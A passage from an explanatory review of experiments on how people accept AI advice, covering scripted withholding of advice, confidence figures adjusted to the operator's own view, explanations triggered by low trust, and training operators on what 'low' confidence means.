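Withholding some advice might still be worthwhile if it made people more willing to accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. The scripted advice always recommended one of the good options.

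One group got advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. For the last two decisions, everyone got a recommendation that differed from their first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

| | Advice on every decision | Some advice withheld |
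|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (the top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among non-experts was not significant, but the effects on the two groups differed significantly. People's accuracy before they saw advice did not explain who responded well, so how expert they felt seems to have mattered instead.

Withholding some advice apparently stopped the experts from losing interest in it. When their first choice was poor, experts who always got advice accepted 57% of it early in the task and 41% later. Experts who had some advice withheld accepted 61% early and 67% later.

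Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who feel able to decide for themselves. The experts reported less mental effort when the AI withheld some advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance. The experts were also no more confident in the AI's recommendations, which fits the earlier finding that refusals don't make a system's other answers seem more certain.

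This is only indirect evidence about hiding low-confidence advice. The researchers withheld advice at random, so the missing recommendations were as good as the others. The AI never gave wrong advice, so the experiment could not measure misuse. Many of the switches were also between good options, which did not improve the decision. When experts started with a poor option, the rise in acceptance was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

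Needless disagreement from the AI may also have made experts in the comparison group less willing to accept advice. On two of the middle four decisions, the AI recommended the other good option to people who had already chosen a good one. However, the researchers found no link between how often the AI had disagreed with the experts and how much advice they later accepted.

### Fitting the confidence figure to the person

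Even a calibrated confidence figure can mislead an operator who makes systematic errors of judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further condition, which they call alignment. If both the AI and the operator are at least as confident in an answer in one set of cases as in another, the answer should be right at least as often in the first set.

This condition does not hold, for example, when an aid recommends Plan A with 60% confidence on a hundred missions and Plan A is right on 60 of them.

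| Operator's own view | Missions | Plan A is right | Plan B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Plan A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Favours Plan B | 50 | 40 | 10 |

An operator might dislike any route through a storm, while the aid recommends such a route only when it saves a lot of fuel. If the aid then recommends Plan A and the operator prefers Plan B because it avoids the storm, that preference is a sign that Plan A saves a lot of fuel.

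An operator who accepts the advice only when they agree with it will be right on 30 missions, half as many as if they accepted all of it. They understand the 60% confidence figure correctly, and it is accurate on average, but Plan A is right 40% of the time when they favour it and 80% of the time when they don't.

To correct this, the designer could have the aid ask for the operator's view first and then adjust its confidence. When the operator favours Plan B, the aid would recommend Plan A with 80% confidence. When the operator favours Plan A, it would recommend Plan B with 60% confidence. An operator who followed this advice would be right on 70 missions.

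Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried such an adjustment in their 2025 card game with a simulated AI. They recruited 302 people to play the version in which the visible cards were misleading. The researchers then calculated the actual share of red cards for each combination of player confidence and AI confidence, and showed these corrected figures to 100 new players. The largest breach of the alignment condition fell from 20 percentage points to 12.

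Among players who began with the worse guess, those who saw the adjusted figures switched to the better one about two percentage points more often than those who saw the original figures. Among players who began with the better guess, those who saw the adjusted figures kept it about two points more often. The adjustment therefore didn't simply make players follow the AI more. But the benefit was small, and the evidence for the first improvement was weak. By comparison, the same experiment found gaps of at least 15 points between players with misleading cards and those without. The researchers expect a finer adjustment to help more, since theirs used only four levels of the players' confidence and five bands of the AI's.

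The method would be hard to use in many jobs. The designer needs records of how similar operators judged similar cases, and the operator has to commit to a view before seeing the advice, which can make people more resistant to it.

### Responding to low trust

Another approach is to give extra support to a recommendation only when the operator's trust is low. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering school science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

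Trust was closely related to whether people accepted the advice. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times.

When a person's trust fell below 5, the next recommendation came with a short explanation in its favour. This reduced disuse at those moments by 13–31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was calibrated or overconfident. The combined rate of disuse and misuse fell by 9–38%, so the explanations did not just replace disuse with misuse. Showing explanations with every recommendation helped less and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

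When trust rose above 8, the AI instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and misuse fell by 10–23%. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced misuse at high trust. At low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, so delay alone doesn't seem to make people accept good advice.

The researchers then repeated the test with a working language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 members of the public. The table covers problems on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

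| | Same display throughout | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Misuse when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right decisions at these moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are the largest reductions in disuse among the remedies described here, but they come from small groups. The analysis pooled all the low-trust moments, so a few very distrustful people could have strongly influenced the result. The method also requires people to report their trust after every decision. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead, their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings, and none detected moments of low trust well.

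This remedy would suit operators whose trust in an aid had fallen because of its low confidence figures. It would not help operators who trust the aid but reject everything it marks as 60%, because their trust would never fall low enough to prompt an explanation. The results also combine advice at every confidence level from 50% to 95%, so they don't show how well the explanations worked when stated confidence was low.

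### Teaching what "low" means

The simplest remedy may be to tell operators that advice marked "low" is right 60 times in 100, and that they should reject it only if they have a good reason to prefer the other plan. Google PAIR similarly warns that people new to a system may not know whether 80% is low for that kind of task, and recommends making clear what to do at each level of confidence.

None of the experiments described so far tested this training on its own. Tatasciore and colleagues taught the percentages to every student who saw labels, so they had no untrained group to compare them with. Li and colleagues warned people that an AI's figures were too low, but did not say by how much. Du and colleagues came closer by giving students different facts about the same threat detector, which changed how often the students checked it. But those facts described the detector's general performance,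 not what a label meant in a particular case.

How much training could help depends on how operators already respond to advice. It could help someone who rejects all advice given at 60% confidence, but the students in the vehicle study were already about as cautious with that advice as they should have been. They would have gained more from learning to accept advice given at 90%.

A proper test would give two groups the same aid with the same labels but teach only one group the percentages. The other would learn only that "low" is the lower of two levels. The experimenter would measure how much correct and wrong advice each group accepted at both levels, and ask how many of the next hundred recommendations they expected to be right. If training mainly stopped people from rejecting everything labeled low, it should change only their response to low-confidence advice. If it also corrected the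 belief that low confidence means a poor system, the trained group should expect more of the aid's advice to be right, and might accept more of it even at 90%.
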